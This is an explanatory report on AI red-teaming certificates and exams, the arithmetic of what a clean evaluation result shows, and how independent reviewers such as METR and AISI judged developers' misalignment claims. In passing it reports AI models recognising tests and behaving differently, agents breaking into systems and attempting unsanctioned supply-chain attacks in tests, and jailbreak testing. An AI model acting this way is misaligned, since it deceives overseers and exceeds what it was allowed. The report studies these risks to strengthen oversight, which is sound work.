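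Some certificates show only that the holder attended a course. Members of Microsoft's AI red team teach *AI Red Teaming in Practice* at the Black Hat security conference. According to the course description, attendees "should be able to probe comfortably any machine learning system" for a well-known list of vulnerabilities by the end. The description mentions no exam, so the instructors hope for this result but have not checked it.

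An exam can show what a certificate holder knows. PECB, a company that certifies professionals, has an exam on auditing AI management systems, which are an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for handling AI. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Provisional Auditor*, someone who passes the exam and accepts PECB's rules and code of ethics can become a provisional auditor. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* lists the same exam for the senior title, plus five years of work, including at least two with AI management systems, and 300 hours of auditing such systems. These extra requirements show that the holder has done the job, but not how well they did it.

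A practical exam shows what a certificate holder could do to particular systems on a particular day. This is the most relevant evidence for red-teaming, because someone can describe an attack correctly without being able to carry it out.

None of these certificates shows that the holder is still competent years later. The security training company OffSec awards two certificates for passing its AI red-teaming exam: OSAI, which never expires, and OSAI+, which lapses after three years unless the holder completes one of three kinds of continuing education. Someone who has not tested an AI system since the exam can keep using the OSAI title for life, and a buyer could easily mistake it for OSAI+.

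### Three courses compared

The training company QA offers a two-day practical course for security professionals, from £3,495 plus tax. It covers nine main topics, from the basics of machine learning to attacks on AI agents, so each gets about an hour and a half. Participants compete in scored exercises, but QA lists no exam. QA issues certificates of achievement at the end of its courses, so a buyer who wants evidence of skill should ask the certificate holder for their exercise scores.

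Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* is a self-paced online course with three practical projects. Learners attack AI models, write down what they tried and what happened, and compare their approach with recorded solutions. The regular price of $1,199 includes the exam and one retake.

OffSec describes its much longer course, *Advanced AI Red Teaming*, as 50 to 100 hours of material for experienced security professionals. Prices start at $1,749.

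| | Two-day course | AIRTP+ | OSAI and OSAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study time | 2 days | About 25 hours | 50–100 hours |
| Prerequisites | Security principles and basic scripting | None, though familiarity with chatbots helps | Solid security fundamentals and basic familiarity with AI |
| Exam | None | 40 questions and two live challenges within 24 hours | 24-hour simulated attack, then up to 24 hours to write a report |
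| Pass standard | None | Not stated on the course page | 75 points out of 100 |
| Expiry | None stated | 2 years | OSAI never, OSAI+ after 3 years |

Only the two shorter courses count as brief training. If OSAI holders turn out to be good evaluators, much of their skill may come from the years of security work they did before the course.

Short courses also differ in which parts of the job they cover. QA's course is mostly about attacking. Noble Desktop's *AI Red Teaming and Assurance*, a 12-hour live course, gives more time to planning a test, documenting the evidence and reporting the findings, but it has no lab. Graduates of both could put "AI red teaming" on a CV, yet one could be nearly useless at work the other does well.

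The terms of a single certificate can also change under similar titles. An alternative sales page, Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Masterclass*, gives the validity of AIRTP+ as one year rather than two. It also encourages holders to tell recruiters they are in "the top 1% of AI Red Teaming experts". Passing an exam can't establish that ranking, because the other 99% haven't been tested. A buyer should ignore it and check the date on the certificate.

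### What OffSec's exam tests

OffSec publishes enough about its exam to show what a pass means. Candidates attack a simulated company network of ten machines. Six form two chains of three, and both chains lead to the server that controls the network. Of the other three, one is a separate AI-focused machine and two have no intentional weaknesses. Each AI-focused machine is worth 15 points, each traditional one 10, and the controlling server 5.

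For these to add up to 100, five of the machines must be AI-focused and two traditional. A candidate who broke into everything except two of the AI-focused machines would score

3 × 15 + 2 × 10 + 5 = 70

and fail. Leaving aside part marks, everyone who passes has therefore broken into at least four of the five AI-focused machines. That is a demanding minimum, and an experienced network attacker who knew nothing about AI could not get round it.

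The exam also tests reporting. OffSec requires a report detailed enough for a competent reader to repeat every attack step by step, and candidates can lose all their points for poor documentation. A proctor monitors each candidate, which makes it harder to have someone else take the exam.

But the exam covers only part of a red-teamer's work. OffSec has already chosen the targets, so candidates don't have to decide which failures would matter to a hospital or a bank. Unlike evaluators on a real project, they also know that there is a way in. The two machines without intentional weaknesses carry no points, so a candidate who raised a false alarm on both would lose time but no marks, and could still pass.

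A pass also doesn't measure detection probability precisely. Someone who missed one AI-focused machine and one traditional one would succeed on six of eight targets and score exactly 75. If the targets were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that person's true success rate would run from 35% to 97%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because a candidate who gets stuck early in a chain may never reach the later machines.

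OffSec allows any tools in the exam and strongly encourages candidates to use AI at every stage, warning that those who don't will probably find it extremely challenging. This makes the exam more like real work, but a pass is then evidence about the candidate and their AI tools together. As the tools improve, a candidate could pass with less skill of their own unless OffSec makes the exam harder. A buyer who needs someone to notice failures that the tools miss should test for that separately.

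The meaning of a pass mark also depends on how the examiners chose it. GIAC, another established certifier, says it used a psychometric standard-setting study to choose the 70% pass mark for its exam on automating security work. In such studies, specialists typically judge how well a barely competent candidate would do on each question. Without such a procedure, 75% on a hard exam may show more skill than 90% on an easy one.

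GIAC is also introducing a practical exam in attacking AI systems. It is selling the exam only with an associated course until February 9, 2027, so few applicants are likely to have the certificate yet.

### Does a pass predict good work?

Even a difficult exam may have low predictive validity, meaning that its results are a poor guide to later performance. The most direct way to check this for a red-teaming certificate would be to give holders and non-holders the same unfamiliar systems with planted flaws some months after the exam and see whether the holders find more flaws.

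None of the providers above gives the results of such a comparison in its course description. Learn Prompting quotes satisfied students and average salaries, but neither testimonials nor salaries measure skill at finding flaws. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says it is difficult to determine the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance, the wider field of checking that AI systems are trustworthy. Until a provider produces figures from such a comparison, a buyer should treat the predictive validity of its certificate as unproven.

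It is reasonable to expect practical exams to predict performance better than written ones, because they test the work itself. OffSec's exam, for example, closely resembles penetration testing, in which people attack computer systems with the owner's permission. The argument is weaker for evaluators who will look for bad medical advice or stereotypes, since breaking into a server requires different knowledge. Even when an exam closely resembles the job, that doesn't prove it predicts performance. The police investigators described earlier had spent years judging suspects, and those with special training were no more accurate than their colleagues.

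If certificate holders did perform better, the reason might be that able people are more likely to take the exam, as with the optional courses discussed earlier. That matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to send its own staff on the course, but not much to a clinic hiring one evaluator.

Suppose certificate holders detect 50% of planted flaws on average, other evaluators detect 40%, and individual scores in each group vary as much as those in MITRE's trial (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen holder would outscore a randomly chosen non-holder only about 62% of the time. The certificate would have some predictive value, but a buyer would choose better by using both people's results on a good work-sample test, if those were available.

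By the same rough formula used earlier for a trial of training, a study would need about

16 × (24 / 10)² ≈ 92

people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A certifier with several hundred candidates could recruit them. It should include people who failed the exam, because leaving them out would narrow the range of scores, as Anthropic's screening of applicants did.

### What official rules ask of evaluators

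The European Union's rules for the most powerful AI models put experience ahead of certificates. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) promise to use evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. As examples of suitable qualifications, the code lists:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
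- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

A 25-hour course would fall far short of every qualification on this list, which doesn't mention certificates. But the code describes these qualifications as "indicative", and the requirement applies to the team, so it seems to leave room for newly trained evaluators who work under qualified colleagues, as suggested earlier. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, so it places no duty on the clinic.

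In most cases the developers must also bring in independent external evaluators, who can be individuals or organisations. They need significant expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. They must not depend on the developer financially or let it control their conclusions. A freelancer could qualify, but might find the security requirements harder to meet than a firm would.

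Developers can go without outside evaluation if they can't find anyone adequately qualified. They must start searching early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A lax interpretation of "adequately qualified" lets in weak evaluators, while a very strict one could leave a model with no outside evaluation.

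ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify organisations' AI management systems (ISO, 2025). These auditors check how a company manages its AI rather than test the AI itself, so one of them could correctly find that a company has a sound procedure for dealing with data leaks without discovering that its AI booking agent leaks data.

The standard sets some requirements for each auditor and others for the team as a whole. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces many of the standard's clauses. Every auditor must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems, auditing principles, and ways of monitoring and measuring an AI management system. Team members can divide up knowledge of the technical side of the client's work. Together,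 they must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the responsible part of the management system. According to the standard, one person may not have all the necessary skills, so certification bodies typically appoint a group.

Other clauses apply to the certification body as an organisation. It must not advise its certification clients on managing AI or carry out their internal audits. Its staff can teach courses open to the public, but only with generic, publicly available information. It also needs insurance or some equivalent to cover damage its mistakes could cause. These rules give the organisation fewer reasons to overlook what an auditor finds, but they don't make the auditor more skilled.

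The checklist includes a more general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires certification bodies to show that their methods of assessing their own staff are effective. Buyers could reasonably ask a company that sells red-teaming exams to show that its assessment methods are effective too.

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance. It could support certificates or a professional register for individuals, certify the processes that assurance firms use, or rely on accreditation of the firms. It chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Best practice is still emerging, so a certificate for a process might suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make firms slower to change their methods. Certification can also be slow and expensive. The government's roadmap cites a survey in which approval under a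 scheme for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average.

The register does not exist yet. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by techUK, a trade association taking part in the project, describes the launch of a consortium to prepare for one. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills that different roles require. According to techUK, in June 2026 the field still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to set and uphold standards.

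The roadmap also states that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, issues any of the existing AI assurance certificates. However, PECB lists UKAS among the bodies that have accredited it to certify people. PECB may have gained this accreditation later, or the accreditation may not cover its AI certificates. Accreditation usually applies to particular activities rather than a whole company, so a buyer should check that it covers the certificate in question.

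### Whether to require a certificate

A certificate with a demanding exam guarantees a minimum level of skill. Without such a certificate, anybody can call themselves an AI red-teamer, and a clinic that has never hired one may not be able to tell a skilled candidate from one who only talks well. Even an imperfect exam can help the clinic tell them apart.

Suppose 100 people apply for such work and 30 of them would do it well. Half of the capable applicants and half of the others have taken an exam that 80% of capable people pass and 20% of the others pass. Then:

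capable holders: 15 × 0.8 = 12

other holders: 35 × 0.2 = 7

About 63% of the certificate holders are capable, compared with 30% of all the applicants, so a buyer with little time gains a lot by considering only holders. But that buyer would also reject 18 of the 30 capable applicants, 15 of whom had never taken the exam.

Retakes make a certificate weaker evidence of skill. If everyone who failed took the exam again with the same chance of passing as before, there would be about 14 capable holders and 13 others, so only 53% would be capable. Some people learn from failing, so the real effect may be smaller. Someone who passed on the first attempt has still given better evidence of skill than someone who passed on the fifth, but both have the same certificate.

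Supporters of professional registration also want to make evaluators accountable. BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, chairs the new consortium and has called for AI assurance professionals to register. The Engineering Council's *Industry news* reports a BCS survey in which 82% of respondents thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered, and 75% said they would trust an IT professional more for being on a public register and answerable to a code of conduct. These figures show that a register could make people more confident, but not that its members would do better work. Unlike an exam certificate that nobody can withdraw, a register could still improve conduct if the body running it investigated complaints and removed people who hid findings or misused confidential data.

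One argument against requiring certificates is that they go out of date quickly. One of Learn Prompting's three projects uses challenges from the original HackAPrompt competition, which its organisers wrote up in 2023. Certifiers can update their exams, but that doesn't update the skills of people who have already passed.

Exams also encourage people to learn whatever the examiners reward. This can be worse when one company writes the course, runs the practice site and sets the exam, because the exam is unlikely to expose anything the course left out. Requiring everyone on a team to hold the same certificate could also give them the same blind spots.

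The most serious objection is that requiring a certificate could shut out people who are good at the work. The clinicians and South Korean students described earlier found real failures after short introductions, but few of them would have spent a thousand dollars and 25 hours to take part, let alone 24 hours attacking a simulated network. An exam in attack techniques also doesn't test whether people can judge a system's effects on society or whether they have specialist knowledge of different sectors. The UK government's research with the Alan Turing Institute concluded that both are essential for AI auditors, along with the ability to judge technical compliance.

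Experienced people may also lack a certificate because they learned at work. According to the roadmap, assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use.

A sensible compromise is to use certificates to shorten the list of applicants, but let any applicant complete a paid work sample instead. For security specialists, a recent pass in a supervised practical exam could reasonably count for a lot, while a certificate of attendance should count for very little. The clinic's nurse doesn't need either credential to judge whether moving an appointment is dangerous. If the clinic hires a company, it should ask about the people who will do the testing, since the company's best-qualified employee may be working for another client.

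### Questions to ask about a certificate

A buyer can put most of these questions to the holder, and the rest to the company that issued the certificate.

- What did the holder have to do? If there was an exam, ask how much of it was practical and whether anyone supervised it.
- Did it test the work you need? An exam in breaking into networks is a poor match for a job that mostly involves judging medical advice.
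- How did the examiners choose the pass mark, and how many people fail? If almost everyone passes, the exam probably adds little to attendance.
- How many attempts did the holder need, and what was their score?
- Did the exam include clean systems, and did candidates lose marks for false alarms?
- When did the holder pass, on what kind of system, and what have they tested since?
- What help did the holder have from AI tools, and will they have the same tools on your project?
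- Does anyone independent check the exam, and can the issuer withdraw the certificate for misconduct?
- Has the issuer compared exam results with later performance on unfamiliar systems? Ask for the number of people, the results of those who failed, and the size of the difference.
- Can the holder show a report from a real or practice project, with confidential details removed? A page of clear, reproducible findings may be more informative than the certificate.

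## Deciding how much an audit or release decision can rest on their findings

Suppose the evaluators report that the clinic's booking agent told a caller the time of another patient's appointment, and the log lists every step. If a colleague follows those steps and gets the same result, it hardly matters whether the evaluator who found the failure had ten years' experience or finished a two-day course last week, because anyone can check it.

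If the team instead found no serious flaw, a colleague has only the search to reproduce, so the result is no more reliable than that search.

### What a clean result does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large this difference is. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the system has a serious flaw, and *d* the detection probability. Assume for now that someone checks and discards false alarms, so a system without a serious flaw always gets a clean result. Then:

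chance of a flaw after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

It is easier to follow with 1,000 systems. If the prior chance of a serious flaw is 30%, then 300 are flawed and 700 are not. An evaluator with a 40% detection probability finds the flaw in 120 of the 300 and misses it in 180. Clean results therefore go to 180 flawed systems and 700 sound ones:

40% detection: 180 / 880 ≈ 20%

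90% detection: 30 / 730 ≈ 4%

The weaker evaluator's work on the 120 systems was useful, but when that evaluator finds no flaw in a system, the chance that the system has one falls only from 30% to 20%.

Applying the same rule to a reproducible failure gives a very different answer. Suppose that one sound system in 1,000 produces a reproducible failure that turns out not to be a serious flaw. If an evaluator with a 10% detection probability reports a failure and a colleague reproduces it, the chance that the flaw is real is 30 / 30.7 ≈ 98%. For an evaluator with a 90% detection probability, it is 270 / 270.7 ≈ 99.7%, so a ninefold difference in skill changes the result by only about two percentage points.

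Organisers can accept findings from strangers if the findings can be reproduced. For five weeks in 2025, the Misalignment Bounty offered awards for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report that it received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine. The organisers could learn from those nine without measuring the entrants' skill, though they had to assess about 33 submissions for each award. If nobody had sent in a good example, they would have learned very little about how safe the agents were, because they couldn't know how well anyone had searched.

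### How much detection a decision needs

The 30% is an estimate, which a developer could base on the share of its earlier releases that turned out to have serious flaws. This estimate matters a great deal when detection is weak. With 40% detection, a clean result lowers a 10% prior probability of a serious flaw to about 6%, but lowers a 60% prior only to about 47%.

A decision-maker can also work backwards from the risk they are willing to accept. If *r* is the highest acceptable chance of a flaw after a clean result, the team needs a detection probability of at least

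*d* = 1 − *r*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *r*)]

In this table the prior is again 30%, and the last column uses the 95% confidence test described earlier.

| Acceptable chance of a flaw | Detection needed | Planted flaws to find in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 10 |
| 5% | 88% | 23 |
| 1% | 98% | 126 |

A large organisation might be able to plant 23 flaws. Hardly anyone could plant 126 distinct ones, and even a very good team of evaluators would probably miss at least one of them. So if a decision requires the chance of a serious flaw to be below 1%, a clean result isn't enough to justify it, however good the evaluators are. The developer would also need other evidence, or would have to limit the damage a flaw could do.

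Anthropic's search of about 481 million records is a real example of this arithmetic. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

The search found all four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about, which served as planted flaws. This result is reassuring, but four out of four shows with 95% confidence only that the detection probability is above about 47%. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside company, so they are closer to one test than to four independent ones. The first scan also set aside about 98% of the records, so Claude would never have seen an incident that left no recognisable sign of internet access.

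### Five evaluators from the same course

Adding evaluators seems an obvious remedy for weak detection. If five people each have a 40% chance of finding a flaw, and their chances are independent, the team's detection probability is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

and a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 3%.

Now suppose the five took the same course, and that 40% of serious flaws are of kinds it taught none of them to look for. Each person finds two-thirds of the remaining 60%. Individually they are as good as before, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 40%, and a test of individuals would not reveal any difference. But the team's detection probability is now

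0.6 × [1 − (1/3)⁵] ≈ 60%

and the chance of a flaw after a clean result is about 15%. Two graduates would already have reached 53%, so the last three add very little, and no number of further graduates could take the team above 60%.

Replacing one of the five with someone who trained elsewhere helps much more. If the newcomer also detects 40% of flaws but is equally likely to catch every kind, the team's detection rate rises to about 76%, and the chance of a flaw after a clean result falls to about 9%.

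The difference between 3% and 15% can change a decision. Suppose a serious flaw would cost the clinic $400,000, and the clinic could prevent that loss by spending $30,000 to have a receptionist check every booking for the first few months. The checks are worth paying for if the chance of a flaw is above 30,000 / 400,000 = 7.5%. A manager who treats the five graduates as independent would put the chance at 3% and skip the checks, but accounting for the course they share raises it to 15%, which is enough to justify them.

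These figures depend on the evaluators working separately, everyone using the full time, and detection rates on planted flaws holding for real ones. The 40% blind spot is invented, though an organiser could estimate the true figure by planting flaws of kinds the course left out. The calculation also allows for only one serious flaw in a flawed system. If there were three, and an evaluator had an independent 40% chance of finding each, a clean result would lower the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 8%, because missing all three is less likely than missing one. Having three flaws would not make detection more likely if all of them were in the blind spot.

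If a team finds four serious flaws and the developer fixes them, the team would still have to search again and find none before a manager could treat the system as clean. The first search showed that the system was prone to serious flaws.

### What METR thought the evidence could rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the models it covered were very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", which roughly means a serious and general tendency to act against their developers' intentions that nobody has noticed. Like a clean result, this claim depends on people having looked for the problem and not found it.

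Anthropic bases the claim on its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training processes, how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It takes each to show that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that it is "very unlikely".

Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only to the extent that they could fail independently. A likely shared weakness is evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. If earlier models behaved well only because they recognised the tests, both Anthropic's good experience with them and its good results for the new models could be misleading. Evaluators would then miss the same problems whatever course they had taken. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.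 In March, the independent evaluator METR (2026) had reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was over how reliably Anthropic's tests would catch misalignment, partly because of evaluation awareness.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A handful of confirmed failures was enough to change its assessment, as one would expect, since a confirmed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

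In October, METR published its view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

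So METR accepted the conclusion, but not that the search for misalignment had established it. This is reasonable, since a model that can't do much damage is fairly safe even if its developer has searched poorly for bad tendencies. But the argument weakens as models become more capable. It also requires tests that can show what a model can't do, and these are running out. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did too well for the tasks to reveal the upper limit of its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

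The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared after Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also complained that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". This affected only one answer, but it is the same mistake as treating an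 untested email tool as safe.

### What evaluators disclose about the search

Someone who relies on another team's clean result needs to know who searched, for how long, with what access and under what instructions. Recent evaluations of leading models provide this information unevenly.

In a September summary, METR (2026) describes its pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave METR access to the model, with visible reasoning, for 10 business days. It also provided the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR names several of the tasks it set, including an open-ended research project, and discloses that the work was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text.

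Those details are useful, especially the ones about access, but we can't tell how many hours were spent testing from the 10 business days that access lasted. In that time, one person working two hours a day would have spent 20 hours on the model, and five people working full time would have spent about 400.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states the conditions of its tests clearly. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test of whether the model would attack targets without permission, including by tampering with software that other people install. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Another AI system simulated everything the model did, so nothing real was at risk, and the testers switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity. GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two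 earlier OpenAI models.

This result is good evidence that the model will attempt such attacks, but it can't show how many would get past the classifiers in normal use. Similarly, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. The page credits the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team rather than named individuals. Readers may well trust a government team, but they can't use that trust to estimate how likely the team is to detect a problem.

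OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, a safety lab. In its safety overview, OpenAI says its confidence that the model resists jailbreaks comes partly from "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing". "Rigorous" is the company's opinion of its own testing, and a reader would learn more from the number of testers and the hours they worked.

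A refusal rate does not measure how likely evaluators are to find new flaws. In its account of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement on those tests, but the rate depends on which attacks OpenAI included. The company also retries past jailbreaks, which is an excellent way to catch old flaws that have returned but does not find new ones. OpenAI relies on red-teamers and automated attackers for that, so a reader would need to know how likely they are to detect a new flaw.

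A small team could describe itself better in a few sentences. The clinic's report might state that four people spent 60 hours testing the booking agent, that three of them had taken the same two-day course in March, and that the team had found 7 of 12 planted flaws in a similar system. The report should also attach the instructions.

### Whether readers can check the evaluators

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outside scientists can judge the evaluators. If evaluators released only a verdict, outsiders would find it very hard to tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks that AI companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify, and would rather investigators produce new evidence than check those claims.

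METR can't always meet this standard. For its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, it published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code. Redactions can be a greater obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but says the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning about the pace of research at Anthropic on trust.

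In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, isn't really independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

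This doesn't show that METR softened anything, and its October review was unflattering. But when a developer can veto publication, readers see only the reviews it allows.

Independence affects the value of a clean result in the same way as skill, because a flaw has to be both found and reported. If a team has a 90% chance of finding a serious flaw and an 80% chance of reporting it under pressure from the developer, its effective detection probability is

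0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

and a clean report leaves about an 11% chance of a flaw instead of 4%. More training would hardly help this team. An agreement that lets it publish without the developer's permission might.

### Reassurance or cheap fault-finding?

Critics have long suspected that red-teaming does more for a company's image than for safety. In 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", though it accepted that the practice can be valuable. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the problems it finds, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones. They add that testing before release cannot anticipate every problem. Even Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, refers to "a healthy dose of skepticism"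 about how well current efforts work.

The arithmetic supports some of this criticism. A company could truthfully announce that outside experts had tested its system and found nothing serious, and most readers would probably take that to mean more than a fall from 30% to 20%.

The reply is that even weak testing finds faults cheaply. Suppose the clinic pays two novices $2,000 for two days' work, and they have only a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one. With a 30% prior and a cost of $400,000 if the flaw reaches patients, the expected saving is

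0.3 × 0.1 × $400,000 = $12,000

or six times what the clinic paid, assuming it can fix the flaw cheaply. Nobody needs to prove that the novices are reliable for this to be worthwhile. Developers could act on the medical workshop's findings, for example, without knowing how many harmful answers the participants had missed.

This reply is convincing as long as the clinic doesn't treat the novices' clean result as a reason to drop a better test. Suppose it had planned a month-long trial in which a receptionist would check every booking, and that this had a 50% chance of catching a serious flaw. Adding the novices would raise the chance to 55%, if the two are independent. If the clinic cancelled the trial because of the novices' result, the chance would fall to 10%, and patients would have been safer if the clinic had never hired them. Critics should therefore look at what a company stopped doing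 because of its red-teaming, as well as how good the red-teaming was.

### A scale of reliance

The amount of evidence an organisation needs about its evaluators depends on how it will use their findings. The scale below ranks these uses from least to most demanding. It is a judgement based on the calculations and studies above, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Use of the findings | Evidence needed about the evaluators |
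|---|---|
| Fix the bugs they report | None, if someone else can reproduce each failure |
| Decide which bugs to fix first | Agreement with specialists on how serious a set of example failures is |
| Compare two versions of a system | Equal time, access and instructions for both versions, and consistent judging |
| Claim that one part of a system appears sound | Logs of what they tried, and the team's detection rate for the relevant kinds of flaw |
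| Contribute to an audit | The same, plus false-alarm rates, independence from the developer, and methods that others can examine |
| Support a release | The same, with detection high enough for the acceptable risk, recent tests on similar systems, and members trained in different places |

Someone who has just finished a two-day course can help find bugs. They can also help compare versions of a system if a specialist settles the doubtful cases, although a blind spot shared by the team would hide the same kinds of flaw in both versions. Claims that part of a system appears sound are harder to justify because they depend on whether the team would have found flaws if there were any. To support such claims, the organisation needs results from a test in which the team looked for planted flaws. A training certificate can replace those results only if its exam measured the same ability.

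One report can support different uses for different parts of a system. For example, a team may have measured its detection rate for failures in the chat window but not in the email tool. The clinic could then reasonably claim that the chat window appears sound, while treating the work on the email tool as a search for bugs.

If the evidence doesn't justify a full release, the organisation can often release less. Suppose the booking agent's evaluators have a team detection rate of 60%, and they report no serious flaw. If the chance of a serious flaw was 30% before testing, it is still about 15% afterwards, which is too high for the clinic to let the agent move urgent appointments unsupervised. But the clinic could deny the agent access to patients' records, let it answer questions about opening hours, and have a receptionist approve every booking it proposes. Meanwhile, a second team that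 took a different course could test the email tool.
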